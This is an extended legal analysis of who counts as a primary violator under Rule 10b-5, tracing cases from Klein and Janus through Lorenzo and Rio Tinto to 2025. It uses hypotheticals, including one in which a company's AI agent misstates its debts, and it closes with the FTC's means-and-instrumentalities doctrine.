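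Ruth would not be liable under this public attribution test. She would have been liable if the report had told readers, with her approval, that her firm had checked the bank balance, even if she never spoke to investors herself.

The courts that adopted the test applied it strictly. In a 2007 case, again involving Deloitte, the Second Circuit held that helping to draft a client's filing was not enough for primary liability, as the law firm Paul Weiss reported. *Maker's Mark* (Guisado, 2012) describes a similar 2010 ruling from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. Investors in a tax-avoidance scheme sued the law firm Proskauer Rose, which had worked behind the scenes on legal opinions supporting the scheme. The investors had never seen the firm's work or known of its role, and they lost.

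Under a public attribution test, a person can avoid liability for a lie by leaving their name off it. This was the SEC's main objection in its brief in *Klein v. Boyd* (Third Circuit, 1998). William Coleman, a stockbroker with a long disciplinary record, had persuaded some of his customers to invest in a new brokerage. In February 1993 his lawyers, Drinker Biddle & Reath, prepared documents that disclosed his record, but the brokerage never delivered them. In November the law firm prepared a second set that omitted the record. The investors received that set and confirmed their investments. The brokerage failed in 1995, and the investors lost a total of $400,000. The law firm's only direct message to them was a one-line note enclosing copies of the signed papers.

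A panel of three judges on the Third Circuit allowed the claim against the law firm. They held that a lawyer could be liable for a client's false document without signing it if:

- the lawyer's role in creating the statement was so substantial that one could fairly call the lawyer its "author" or "co-author";
- the lawyer knew that the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about it;
- the lawyer knew that investors would rely on the statement, or was reckless about it; and
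- the investors proved the other elements of primary liability.

The investors had to show that they relied on the statement, but they did not have to know who had written it.

The law firm asked the full court to rehear the case. The SEC supported the investors but proposed its own test, under which anyone who, "acting alone or with others", creates a misrepresentation with the required state of mind (scienter) is a primary violator. The agency argued that someone who writes a lie and hides behind a client's name is deceiving investors "indirectly", a word in section 10(b). It warned that a public attribution rule would protect public relations firms and company employees as well as lawyers. It also thought that honest professionals already had enough protection, since an investor must allege specific facts that strongly suggest scienter before a case can proceed.

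The SEC had its own reason to want a broad definition of who makes a false statement, because it did not get its present powers over helpers from Congress until 2010. After that, the definition mattered less to the SEC but as much as before to private investors.

Ruth created the false bank balance, so she would be liable under the SEC's creator test. She would not be liable if she had written only an accurate section about the company's land, even if she knew that a colleague's figure for the bank balance was false. The SEC said that writing a truthful part of a document does not make someone the creator of a lie in another part. The substantial participation test has no such limit.

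According to the lawyers Keyko and Gross, the parties in *Klein* settled before the full court could rule on the test. The SEC then refiled its brief in the litigation over Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, though it rarely files trial-court briefs in cases where it isn't a party. Judge Melinda Harmon adopted the test. Under her ruling, according to FindLaw's *Con*, a person who writes misrepresentations for investors can be a primary violator "even if the idea for those misrepresentations came from someone else". *Con* opposes the ruling and argues that it muddied the law on professionals' liability.

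The creator test did less well in the appeals courts. In 2010 the Second Circuit heard a case in which investors in the collapsed broker Refco accused the law firm Mayer Brown of drafting false passages in Refco's offering documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in a brief that the SEC had urged broad definitions for fifteen years and that courts had "consistently rejected these efforts". That was an exaggeration, given the Enron ruling, but Mayer Brown won because the documents named it as Refco's lawyers without attributing any of the false passages to it.

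### *Stoneridge* and the set-top boxes

Ruth wrote words that investors read, but the defendants in *Stoneridge* (2008), Scientific-Atlanta and Motorola, wrote nothing for the investors in that case. They sold set-top boxes to Charter Communications, a cable television company that later published false accounts. In late 2000 Charter's executives realised they would miss the company's cash-flow target by $15 million to $20 million.

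Quimbee's *Stoneridge Investment Partners, LLC v. Scientific-Atlanta, Inc* gives the outline of what happened next: Charter overpaid for equipment, and the supplier agreed to spend the extra money on advertising with Charter. The investors' complaint, which the courts had to assume was true, described the arrangement in more detail:

1. Scientific-Atlanta raised its price by $20 a box. Motorola signed a contract that required Charter to pay it $20 for every box that Charter ordered but did not take, and both sides expected Charter to fall short.
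2. The suppliers used this money to buy advertising time from Charter at inflated prices.
3. Charter counted the advertising money as revenue immediately, but treated the payments for the boxes as an investment in equipment, whose cost it could spread over later years. For every thousand boxes, $20,000 went from Charter to a supplier and back again, and Charter's revenue rose by about that much.
4. The companies disguised the connection so that Charter's auditor would not notice it. Scientific-Atlanta sent Charter papers falsely claiming that its production costs had risen. The companies also backdated the contracts for the boxes, so that they seemed to be a month older than the advertising contracts.
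5. Charter published accounts that overstated its revenue and operating cash flow by about $17 million.

Charter's investors sued the suppliers along with Charter. A Missouri trial court and the Eighth Circuit dismissed the claims against the suppliers. But Next TV's *Supremes Toss Suit vs. SA, Motorola* explains that the Ninth Circuit then ruled in an unrelated case that outsiders who engage in deceptive conduct can sometimes be liable. The Supreme Court agreed to resolve the conflict, and the suppliers won five to three.

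Justice Kennedy, who had also written *Central Bank*, accepted that conduct such as signing a sham contract can be deceptive. The investors lost because they could not show that they had relied on the suppliers' conduct. The suppliers had no duty to disclose to Charter's shareholders, and the public had never heard of the sham contracts, so neither of the usual presumptions of reliance applied. The investors argued that people who rely on a company's accounts also rely on the transactions behind them. Kennedy replied that this argument would expose anyone who did business with a listed company to lawsuits from its shareholders.

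He also thought the suppliers' deception was too remote from the investors' decision to buy. Charter had misled its auditor and published the false accounts, and nothing the suppliers did had made it "necessary or inevitable" for Charter to record the transactions as it had. He added that investors could not call the same conduct a scheme to get around Congress's 1995 decision to leave aiding and abetting claims to the SEC.

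Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Justices Souter and Ginsburg. He thought *Central Bank* was a very different case because the bank there had done nothing deceptive, whereas these suppliers had signed and backdated sham contracts. Charter could not have inflated its revenue without the suppliers, who knew why it wanted the contracts. Stevens thought it was enough that their deception had foreseeably produced the false accounts investors relied on. He accused the majority of inventing a stricter test of causation with no basis in earlier cases.

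Stevens had a point about the phrase "necessary or inevitable". A company can almost always decide at the last moment to tell the truth, so judges who take the phrase literally will hold almost no one liable to investors for supplying the company with false material. Kennedy's worry about lawsuits against ordinary trading partners is more persuasive, though Scientific-Atlanta and Motorola were hardly ordinary if the complaint was accurate. *Stoneridge* protects even people who knowingly take part in a fraud, if the public never learns of their deception.

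### *Janus* and "ultimate authority"

*Stoneridge* did not define what it means to make a statement. The Court did that three years later, in a case about three related businesses:

- **The parent.** Janus Capital Group was a listed company that created a family of mutual funds, which pool money from many investors.
- **The fund.** Janus Investment Fund issued the funds' prospectuses. It was a separate legal entity with its own board of trustees, and it belonged to the people who had put money into the funds.
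- **The adviser.** Janus Capital Management, a subsidiary of the parent, ran the funds from day to day. Its employees drafted and reviewed the prospectuses, and all of the fund's officers were also officers of the adviser.

The prospectuses gave the impression that the funds discouraged market timing. A mutual fund like these sets its price once a day, so a trader who knows that the price is based partly on out-of-date share prices can buy in cheaply and sell soon afterwards, at the expense of long-term investors. In September 2003 the attorney general of New York, Eliot Spitzer, accused the adviser of allowing market timing. Investors withdrew their money and the adviser's fees fell. The parent depended on those fees, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value.

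The plaintiffs, led by First Derivative Traders, owned shares in the parent but sued over documents written for the fund's customers. The trial judge dismissed their claim for that reason. The Fourth Circuit revived it, reasoning that investors know mutual funds have no staff of their own and would have assumed the adviser wrote or approved the prospectuses. Guisado notes that one prospectus listed only the adviser under the heading "Management of the Fund".

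The Supreme Court reversed on 13 June 2011, by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the opinion, and SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* records that Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Scalia, Kennedy and Alito joined it. Thomas began with grammar, reasoning that to make a statement is to state something, just as to make a complaint is to complain. He concluded that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it, and that anyone without that control can only suggest what to say.

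Krueger-Wyman thinks the case was rightly decided but finds a gap in this reasoning. Asking who stated something usually means asking who spoke, and the speaker may not have had ultimate authority over the words. For example, a press secretary makes statements that the president could forbid.

Thomas illustrated the rule with a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech. The speaker still decides what stays in, and so makes the statement. The adviser's lawyers had offered this comparison, using the president of the United States as their example. Thomas thought the investors saw the adviser more as a playwright whose lines an actor delivers, and he rejected that comparison. He concluded that the fund had made the statements, however much influence the adviser had in practice, because the fund was legally independent of the adviser and it alone had a legal duty to file the prospectuses.

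The SEC had asked the Court to read "make" as "create". Thomas refused, because that reading would let investors sue people who supplied false information for someone else to use, which he thought would undermine *Central Bank*. The ruling ended the SEC's creator test and the substantial participation test for claims under limb (b). The company made the statement, because it had final say over the report and published it. Ruth is therefore not liable to investors under limb (b), even though she invented the bank balance.

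Attribution still matters but is no longer the test. Thomas wrote that when a document names someone as the source of a statement, or the circumstances imply it, this is ordinarily "strong evidence" that the statement belongs to that person and nobody else. In a footnote he went further, writing that "attribution is necessary". Krueger-Wyman takes this to mean that a maker needs both control and attribution. But the footnote is about people who make a statement indirectly, through someone who repeats it, so it may not apply to those who publish a statement themselves. If the report had quoted Ruth, with her permission, as confirming the bank balance, she would have made that statement.

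In another footnote, Thomas rejected the investors' argument that the parent was responsible for what the prospectuses said because they had appeared on its website. Merely hosting a document on a website, he wrote, does not show that the host has adopted it as its own statement or controls what it says. He pointed out that the SEC publishes thousands of companies' prospectuses on its site without making the statements in them. His remark covers only hosting, not rewriting a document or telling readers that it is accurate.

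### Breyer's innocent board

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan. He saw nothing in ordinary English that limits a statement to one maker. Cabinet members make statements the president could overrule, and company officials make statements their boards could forbid. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, he thought managers, trustees and officers might make the statements in a prospectus "separately or together". He would have looked at who controlled the document, who took part in writing it and whom the audience would have thought responsible. He wrote that the adviser's involvement "could hardly have been greater".

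Breyer then described a case in which dishonest managers write a false prospectus for their board, which believes it and publishes it. The managers do not have ultimate authority over the prospectus, so they are not its makers. The board or the company has that authority, but the board does not know the prospectus is false, so it lacks scienter. Investors therefore have nobody to sue under limb (b). The SEC may also have trouble pursuing the managers as aiders and abettors, because there is no primary violator.

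Section 20(b) of the 1934 Act may offer an answer. It forbids people from doing through someone else what they could not lawfully do themselves, and the managers in Breyer's example seem to have done that. Thomas declined to decide whether the section makes people liable for acting through an innocent intermediary.

Critics thought mutual funds were the worst possible setting for the majority's rule. Guisado quotes the law professor William Birdthistle, who called a fund "an empty marionette" and said the ruling left nobody responsible. If Birdthistle is right about funds, the playwright was the better comparison, because an actor is expected to deliver the lines as written. Guisado also points out that the Court gave no weight to the views of the SEC, which had written the rule the Court was interpreting.

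The best textual argument for the majority comes from another part of the 1934 Act, Section 18, which lets investors sue anyone who shall "make or cause to be made" a false statement in certain SEC filings. The adviser's lawyers pointed out that Congress would not have needed the words "cause to be made" if making a statement included causing someone else to make it. This is good evidence of how Congress used "make" in 1934, but weaker evidence of what the SEC meant by it in Rule 10b-5, which it wrote eight years later. Krueger-Wyman also values a clear rule because it lets professionals know in advance when they can be sued. But Krueger-Wyman accepts that this rule leaves investors without a remedy, and wants Congress to give regulators more power to make up for it.

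### Executives, owners and signatories after *Janus*

Some investors argued that *Janus* applied only to separate companies, not to a company's own staff. Courts mostly disagreed. Guisado describes an Ohio case in which three officers allegedly falsified financial information on the orders of their chief executive and finance chief. The judge at first let the case proceed, but dismissed it after *Janus* because the three had no ultimate authority over what the company published. A court in Washington state also dismissed claims against three officers of Coinstar who allegedly helped prepare and distribute false earnings forecasts.

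Executives who sign documents or speak for the company face a greater risk of liability. A court treated an executive vice president of the drug company Merck as the maker of statements he gave in that role, because he had authority to speak for Merck and had signed its SEC forms. In a case against an officer of the software company Mercury Interactive, the judge rejected the claim that she had made the statements in financial reports she only helped prepare. He allowed the claim for proxy statements (documents that ask shareholders for their votes), which she had both prepared and signed.

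Courts also considered names and photographs when deciding whether an officer had made a statement. One court allowed a claim to proceed against an officer whose name was in bold type on the first page of an offering document. Another held that an officer's photograph was not enough to prove that he had made the statement it accompanied.

Most courts have also distinguished between controlling a company and controlling what it says. In *Kerr v. Exobox*, a defendant who allegedly owned about 90 percent of a company was not the maker of its filings. A New York court reached the same result when investors who had lost money with Bernard Madoff sued OIS. OIS owned all the voting shares of the firm that had issued the misleading documents, and could appoint and remove that firm's directors. Owners like these may still be liable as control persons.

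A different New York judge reached the opposite result in a case about EnergySolutions, which sold shares to the public in 2007. ENV Holdings was its sole shareholder before the sale. The judge held that ENV had also made the statements in the offering documents, because the documents disclosed that ENV controlled the company's actions, including the sale of its stock. ENV and OIS had similar power over their subsidiaries, but only the EnergySolutions investors had learned of that control from the offering documents. Attribution therefore seems to have mattered more than the words "ultimate authority" suggest.

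The EnergySolutions ruling also shows that a statement can have more than one maker. In 2016 the Second Circuit agreed, holding that a jury could find Pfizer had made certain statements about the painkiller Celebrex that its partner companies issued. Two companies can share control of a statement by agreeing that neither will publish without the other's consent, although joint makers fit a little awkwardly with the word "ultimate".

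Outside lawyers and accountants who only draft documents have often avoided liability in private suits under *Janus*, but prosecutors can still charge them. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit refused to apply *Janus* to the conviction of Thomas Prousalis, a lawyer who had pleaded guilty to securities fraud over false offering documents he had worked on.

The SEC can also use section 17(a)(2) of the 1933 Act, which does not contain the word "make". It forbids obtaining money or property "by means of" an untrue statement when offering or selling securities. In a 2012 case against Brian Stoker, who had helped to structure and market a complex mortgage investment at a bank, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a person can violate this section by using a false statement that someone else prepared. Rakoff read the section more broadly than the Supreme Court had read limb (b) in *Janus*, partly because investors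 cannot sue under it. Private plaintiffs have turned instead to limbs (a) and (c), whose reach the Supreme Court considered in *Lorenzo* in 2019.

### A statement whose content nobody chose

In all of these cases a person had written the false statement, and the dispute was about whether that person or someone else had made it. In version C of the lithium example, the company's AI agent wrongly told the buyer that the company had no debts, and no person wrote that statement. The company had decided to let the agent answer investors, so it had authority over whether and how to communicate, but nobody exercised authority over the content of that answer.

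A court could hold that the company made the statement anyway, because a company can have authority over a statement without using it. The company could have written the answers itself, stopped the agent from discussing its finances, or switched it off. *Janus* supports this reading. The adviser's staff drafted and reviewed the prospectuses, but the Court treated the fund as the maker of the statements in them without asking how closely its trustees had read them. The agent also appeared on the company's website, so investors would naturally attribute its answers to the company.

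The company's best reply draws on the speechwriter comparison. A speaker is responsible for a speech partly because he can read the draft and cross out a line. Nobody at the company could do that before the buyer received her answer. If authority requires a real opportunity to approve the words, the answer had no maker, and limb (b) does not apply to it.

The first reading is more convincing. Under the second, a company could avoid being the maker of a statement by not reading it, much as the lawyers in *Klein* could have avoided liability under the attribution test by leaving their name off. But the first reading works well only when one company has all the power. Suppose one business sets its software to publish automatically, and another controls the instructions that shape what the software writes. The first business controls whether and how to communicate, and the second has some control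 over the content. Thomas's definition gives both kinds of authority to the same maker, and *Janus* has no rule for when different companies hold them.

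## 2019 to 2026: who takes part in a fraudulent scheme

*Janus* settled who makes a statement under limb (b) of Rule 10b-5. It left open whether someone who passes on another person's lie can be liable under limbs (a) and (c), which ban schemes to defraud and acts that operate as a fraud. Lawyers call liability under these two limbs scheme liability. Three federal appeals courts had required more than a false statement for a scheme claim, so a person who only forwarded one had a good defence. In 2019, in a case about two emails, the Supreme Court removed most of that defence.

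### Lorenzo's emails

Francis Lorenzo was director of investment banking at Charles Vista, a brokerage in Staten Island, New York. His boss, Gregg Lorenzo (no relation), owned the firm. Francis Lorenzo's only investment banking client was Waste2Energy, a start-up that hoped to generate electricity by turning solid waste into gas. In autumn 2009 Charles Vista was trying to sell up to $15 million of Waste2Energy's debentures, a kind of unsecured debt. Francis Lorenzo would receive 7 to 9 percent of whatever he raised.

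That June, Waste2Energy had reported total assets of about $14 million, including more than $10 million of intellectual property. But the technology did not work. On 1 October the company announced that its intellectual property was worthless and that its total assets at the end of March had been $370,552. The D.C. Circuit's *Francis Lorenzo v. SEC* (2017) records that Lorenzo's secretary alerted him to the announcement the same day and the company's finance chief emailed him an explanation four days later.

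On 14 October Lorenzo emailed two potential investors and told them that the debentures came with "3 layers of protection":

- Waste2Energy had more than $10 million in "confirmed assets".
- It had purchase orders and letters of intent worth more than $43 million. In fact it had no outstanding orders, only a non-binding letter from a possible customer in the Caribbean.
- Charles Vista had agreed to raise more money to repay the investors if necessary. The SEC found no such agreement, and Lorenzo admitted that the firm did not have the resources.

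Gregg Lorenzo had supplied the text and told Francis to send it. Francis pasted it into the emails and said in them that he was writing at Gregg's request. He signed them with his own name and title and invited the investors to call him with questions. The SEC fined him $15,000 and barred him from the securities industry for life.

Lorenzo appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which agreed that he had not made the statements because his boss had ultimate authority over them. But it held that he had violated limbs (a) and (c), along with section 17(a)(1) of the 1933 Act, which uses the same words as limb (a). The judges thought his case was very different from *Janus* and *Stoneridge*, where investors had not seen the defendants' involvement, because Lorenzo had written to investors directly and "effectively vouched" for what he sent them. The court told the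 SEC to reconsider the penalties because the agency had chosen them in the mistaken belief that Lorenzo had made the statements.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented. The official who presided over Lorenzo's trial at the SEC had found that Lorenzo sent the emails without thinking about their contents. The agency's commissioners, who had not heard him testify, called this implausible. Kavanaugh objected that they had no good reason to overrule the official who had heard him, and that someone who pays no attention to a message cannot intend to deceive anyone with it. He added that Lorenzo had only passed on his boss's statements, so even if Lorenzo did intend to deceive, he was at most an aider and abettor.

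The majority replied that Lorenzo himself had argued on appeal that he believed the statements, and he could hardly have believed them without considering them. It accepted, though, that someone who forwards information without considering whether it is true might have a defence. Software forwards nearly everything that way, but whether its owner can still have the required intent is a separate question.

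### Breyer's majority and Thomas's dissent

In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme ruling six to two. Kavanaugh, by then a justice, took no part. Justice Breyer, who had written the dissent in *Janus*, wrote the majority opinion. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, who had been in the *Janus* majority, joined it.

Lorenzo no longer challenged the finding that he had meant to deceive the investors, so the Court only had to decide whether limbs (a) and (c) covered what he did. Breyer used dictionary definitions, in which a scheme is a plan, an artifice is a trick, and an act is something a person does. He thought sending investors false information to cheat them easily fitted these definitions.

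Lorenzo argued that only limb (b) applies to false statements, because limb (b) would be superfluous if the other limbs covered them too. Breyer answered that the limbs had always overlapped, and that as early as 1945 the SEC had found that a single misstatement violated two of them. He also worried that, on Lorenzo's reading, a person who knowingly spread a false statement might escape all liability if its maker honestly believed it.

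*Janus* still protects some people after this ruling. Breyer wrote that it would preclude liability for someone who "neither makes nor disseminates false information" and is not involved in some other form of fraud. Investors cannot hold Ruth, the accountant who invented the lithium company's bank balance, liable if all she did was draft the report. If she also emailed it to investors, knowing the figure was false, she would be in Lorenzo's position.

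In *Janus*, Breyer raised the problem of dishonest managers who write a false prospectus that an innocent board publishes. *Lorenzo* solves only part of this problem, because it covers a guilty person who spreads an innocent person's statement. The managers send nothing to investors, so a court could hold them liable only by treating their deception of the board as another form of fraud.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought that "device", "scheme" and "artifice" all require some planning. Lorenzo had planned nothing, since his boss chose the wording and the recipients. Thomas also relied on the principle that a specific provision takes priority over a general one. Limb (b) deals specifically with false statements and applies only to their makers, so he thought the SEC should not avoid that limit by calling the same conduct a scheme. He predicted that *Janus* would become "a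 dead letter" and that investors would be able to sue almost anyone who had helped with a false statement.

Thomas also answered Breyer's point about the innocent maker, arguing that a maker who did not know the statement was false may still have violated section 17(a)(2) of the 1933 Act, which does not require scienter. This would help the SEC in some cases, but not private investors.

The dissent is right that, under the majority's reading, limb (b) adds little to the other limbs when the defendant intended to defraud. But the dissent's prediction about *Janus* was exaggerated, because people who only draft, research or edit a false statement remain outside the holding.

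### What counts as dissemination

The Court did not define "disseminate". Lorenzo was an easy case because he wrote to two people and attached a false description of what he wanted them to buy. Breyer contrasted him with a mailroom clerk, for whom liability "would typically be inappropriate".

Most mailroom clerks do not know what is in the envelopes, so the intent requirement protects them anyway. Thomas's harder example was a secretary who knows a message is false and sends it from her own account because her boss asks her to. He agreed with the majority that she should not be liable, but found nothing in its reasoning that would protect her.

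Lorenzo's seniority may distinguish him from a secretary who sends her boss's message. Breyer mentioned that Lorenzo was a vice president and had invited questions, and the D.C. Circuit stressed that he had put his reputation behind the emails. The secretary does not vouch for the message in the same way. But when Breyer summarised the rule, he wrote that people who "disseminate false statements with intent to defraud" are primarily liable, without mentioning rank or reputation. A court that follows this summary would have to hold the secretary liable too if she shared her boss's aim of cheating investors.

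It is also unclear how directly a person must communicate with investors. Suppose the lithium promoter has a partner who knows that the supply contract is invented. The partner disseminates the advertisement if he forwards it to his own mailing list, but not if he only improves its wording and hands it back. An app that returns a draft to its user is much like the partner who improves the wording. An app that posts the advertisement itself is closer to the partner who forwards it, though the app's builder probably does not know that the claim is false.

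Hosting is harder to classify. The *Janus* footnote about documents on a website addressed who makes a statement, not whether a host disseminates one. A social network does more than passively host an advertisement when its algorithms choose who sees it, and the lawsuits over Meta's AI advertising tools raise the question of whether that counts as dissemination.

### Can an investor rely on a disseminator?

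*Lorenzo* was an SEC case, so the agency did not have to prove reliance. Breyer addressed the issue only briefly, writing that even if reliance mattered, Lorenzo had sent false statements directly to investors to get them to act, which was "far from the kind of concealed fraud at issue in *Stoneridge*." This suggests that an investor who bought debentures because of Lorenzo's email could have sued him.

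The case is harder when the investor never noticed the disseminator. Suppose the promoter's partner pays an anonymous messaging service to send the advertisement to 100,000 phones, and a buyer acts on it without knowing the partner exists. The partner could argue that the buyer relied on the promoter's claim and not on him. The D.C. Circuit's opinion would help him a little, because the court emphasised that Lorenzo's involvement was "transparent" to the people he wrote to.

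The buyer has the better argument. The suppliers in *Stoneridge* won because their sham contracts stayed hidden from the public, but the partner's deceptive act was putting the advertisement in front of the buyer. She saw it and bought the shares because of it. If a court also required that he be named, it would bring back the public attribution test for a part of the rule that does not mention statements.

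Courts presume reliance when a defendant withholds information it has a duty to disclose, so some investors have tried to avoid proving reliance by describing a scheme as one big omission. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Owens v. FirstEnergy Corp* (August 2025) makes this difficult. Investors accused FirstEnergy, an Ohio energy company, of bribing politicians to secure a bailout for its nuclear plants while telling the market that it was pursuing "legislative solutions". They argued that the court should presume reliance because the company had concealed the bribery.

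The judges sorted the allegations into thirteen groups and concluded that every one was a misrepresentation. They held that when a case involves both misrepresentations and omissions, investors get the presumption only if all of the following are true:

1. The omitted facts are more than the truth behind the false statements.
2. The investors could not practically prove reliance by pointing to a misrepresentation.
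3. The claims do not focus mainly on misrepresentations.
4. The omissions would have had an effect even without the misrepresentations.

The lithium buyer would fail this test. The advertisement omitted that there was no supply contract, but that is just the truth that the false claim concealed, and she can say whether she read the claim and acted on it.

### *Rio Tinto* and "something beyond"

After *Lorenzo*, the SEC argued in a case against Rio Tinto that false statements alone were enough for scheme liability. Rio Tinto, a mining company, had bought a coal mine in Mozambique for $3.7 billion in 2011 and expected to ship most of the coal by barge down the Zambezi River. According to the SEC's complaint, the coal was poorer than expected, Mozambique's government refused to allow the barges, and the necessary rail infrastructure would have cost more than $16 billion.

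The mine's managers allegedly told Rio Tinto's chief executive and finance chief in May 2012 that it was worth minus $680 million. In August, the company filed accounts that still valued the mine at more than $3 billion, and a few days later it sold $3 billion of bonds. It eventually sold the mine for $50 million.

The SEC alleged that the company and the two executives engaged in a scheme by corrupting the audit when they failed to correct what the auditors and the board's audit committee had heard about the mine. The trial judge thought these allegations amounted only to misstatements and omissions. She also distinguished the executives from Lorenzo, because the SEC accused them only of failing to stop others from spreading misleading statements.

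In *SEC v. Rio Tinto* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld her decision. The judges held that a scheme claim requires "something beyond misstatements and omissions, such as dissemination." They thought that without this requirement, limb (b) would become pointless and investors could sue aiders and abettors who had only helped to prepare a statement, by treating them as primary violators.

The court also worried that investors might relabel their cases as scheme claims to avoid a requirement in the 1995 Act. Private plaintiffs who sue over misleading statements must specify each statement and explain why it was misleading, but scheme claims are exempt. This concern is sensible in private suits but a weak reason to restrict the SEC, which the requirement does not bind. The Second Circuit applied its rule to both private suits and SEC cases.

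The ruling is narrower than it first appears, because the court accepted the trial judge's description of the claims without checking it and left open whether corrupting an audit or hiding information from auditors would be enough for scheme liability. Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Confirms the Scope of Scheme Liability Under Rule 10b-5* suggests that the SEC may turn to aiding-and-abetting claims against executives who neither make nor spread false statements.

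The law firm O'Melveny thought *Rio Tinto* might have created a conflict between the appeals courts. A year earlier, in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), investors led by Rhode Island had accused Google's parent company of hiding a security flaw in its social network, Google+. The trial judge dismissed the whole complaint without discussing the scheme claims, and the Ninth Circuit revived the scheme claims. The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors and officers, warned defence lawyers that they must now answer scheme claims separately, even when those claims are about false statements.

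According to Bloomberg Government's *Securities Fraud Liability Ill-Defined Seven Years Post-Lorenzo* (2026), the Ninth Circuit allows a scheme claim based only on a misstatement, while the Sixth Circuit has joined the Second in requiring additional conduct. The disagreement matters most to people who made a false statement themselves, because someone who knowingly spreads another person's lie can be liable under either approach.

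### Spreading one's own false statement

*Rio Tinto* gave dissemination as an example of the additional conduct that turns a misstatement into a scheme, but almost everyone who makes a false statement also sends it to somebody. On 16 July 2025 a federal trial court in Brooklyn considered whether sending one's own false statement was enough to make it a scheme.

The case was about Medly Health, a digital pharmacy that has since closed. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, the SEC alleged that a manager entered hundreds of fictitious prescriptions into the company's system, often billing them to insurers that did not exist, and so created at least $70 million of fake revenue. The SEC also alleged that the chief executive and the finance chief used the inflated figures to raise money from investors, and that the finance chief knew the revenue was wrong, even if he did not know why.

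The judge let the SEC proceed against the finance chief for making false statements but dismissed the scheme claim against him. Under *Janus*, a person makes a statement if he controls its words and whether to communicate it, so sending out his own statement could not be "something beyond" the statement itself. The judge acknowledged that the question was unsettled. Two rulings in the neighbouring federal court in Manhattan, *SEC v. Amah* in 2023 and *CarLotz* in 2024, had already reached opposite conclusions.

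The manager was in a worse position. He had told investors nothing, but the judge called the allegations against him "a textbook scheme-liability claim" because he had fabricated the prescriptions. He also faced a claim for aiding and abetting the finance chief's misstatements. Similarly, if Ruth wrote a false bank balance into someone else's report, she would be drafting, but if she forged the bank statements behind it, her conduct would look much more like the manager's. An investor who sued her over the forgery would still have to overcome *Stoneridge*, since the public never saw the forged documents, but the SEC would not.

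### The boundary in 2026

The Bloomberg article is by two lawyers at Sidley Austin, a firm that represented the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as an outside supporter of the defendants in *Rio Tinto*. They want courts to keep scheme liability narrow, but their survey is useful to either side. They report that many courts now agree that investors must prove the defendant committed a deceptive or manipulative act, with scienter, to further a scheme to defraud investors, and that the act caused a loss to investors who relied on it. The scheme must be aimed at investors, so a company that cheats its customers or advertisers has not violated Rule 10b-5 just because the proceeds inflated its profits.

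Courts still disagree about which acts are deceptive enough. One accepted a marketing programme designed to drive up share prices. Another accepted the concealment of bribery from a company's auditors, which is close to the question that *Rio Tinto* left open. But courts have rejected schemes based on dismissing employees who knew the truth, or on collecting confidential documents about the false statements. According to Bloomberg Government, the main distinction is whether the conduct was deceptive in itself. Dismissing an employee may help to hide a fraud without communicating anything false.

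Failing to act can occasionally be enough for scheme liability. The Tenth Circuit upheld it against a man who knew that investors had been falsely assured he had no conflict of interest and did not correct the statement. The Sidley lawyers doubt that courts will extend scheme liability this far, because *Macquarie* held that limb (b) does not cover pure omissions. The man also had particular reason to speak because the false statement was about him, so the case against a platform that fails to remove a stranger's false advertisement would be much weaker.

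### The "modified creator" proposal

Lieberman (2021), in *Lorenzo v. SEC and the Expansion of Scheme Liability*, proposes a broader rule for limbs (a) and (c), called the "modified creator standard". Under it, a defendant could be a primary violator if they were effectively the author of the false statement or were responsible for its reaching the investors it deceived, provided that the plaintiff proves scienter and the other elements. Ruth would be liable as the author of the false balance, although the company published it.

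The proposal revives much of the creator test that the SEC urged before *Janus*, and it is open to Justice Thomas's objection that such a test would again allow suits against aiders and abettors. Investors could sue the same drafters under a different part of the rule. Lieberman says the standard would preserve the line between primary and secondary liability because it would cover only some of the people who take part in a false statement. A bank that delays an appraisal, as in *Central Bank*, would presumably remain a helper.

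The half of the test about reaching investors is close to the Court's holding in *Lorenzo*, but the half about authorship is hard to reconcile with Breyer's assurance that *Janus* protects people who neither make nor disseminate a statement. The Second Circuit read *Lorenzo* the same way in 2022, when it declined to impose primary liability on people who only help to prepare a statement. If courts adopted the authorship half, it would matter a good deal to companies whose software writes false statements for others to publish, though investors would still have to prove that those companies intended to deceive or were reckless.

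### A checklist

These facts have supported scheme liability:

- Lorenzo sent investors another person's statements, knowing they were false, under his own name and title.
- The Medly manager allegedly fabricated the records behind the company's false revenue figures.
- A defendant hid bribery from auditors in order to falsify public accounts.
- A defendant knew that investors had received a false assurance about his own conflict of interest, and left it uncorrected.

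These have not been enough on their own:

- The adviser in *Janus* drafted a statement that someone else published.
- The Medly finance chief sent out his own false statements, although another New York judge has treated that as a scheme.
- Rio Tinto's executives allegedly failed to stop other people from spreading misleading statements.
- A company dismissed employees who knew the truth.
- A clerk delivers a message without knowing that it is false.

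## 1922 to 2025: liability for supplying the means of deception

Under Rule 10b-5, an accountant like Ruth can invent a bank balance, give it to a client to publish, and owe investors nothing. Consumer-protection law is stricter for people in her position. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair competition and consumer deception, can treat a company that gives others the means to deceive as a violator in its own right. Lawyers call this the means and instrumentalities doctrine.

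### Underwear, clocks and vacuum cleaners

The Winsted Hosiery Company sold underwear to shops in cartons with labels such as "Natural Wool" and "Australian Wool". None of the underwear was all wool, and some contained as little as ten percent. The FTC ordered the company to stop using these labels unless they also disclosed the other fibres. A federal appeals court set the order aside, but the Supreme Court reversed in *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922).

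The company argued that the trade knew such labels meant part cotton, so it had not deceived the shops it dealt with. It also argued that if shoppers misunderstood the labels, or a dishonest retailer lied about them, that was not unfair competition by the manufacturer. Justice Louis Brandeis answered that the labels were the main cause of the deception and had misled even some retailers' buyers and sales staff. He added that the law had long treated anyone who "furnishes another with the means of consummating a fraud" as a wrongdoer.

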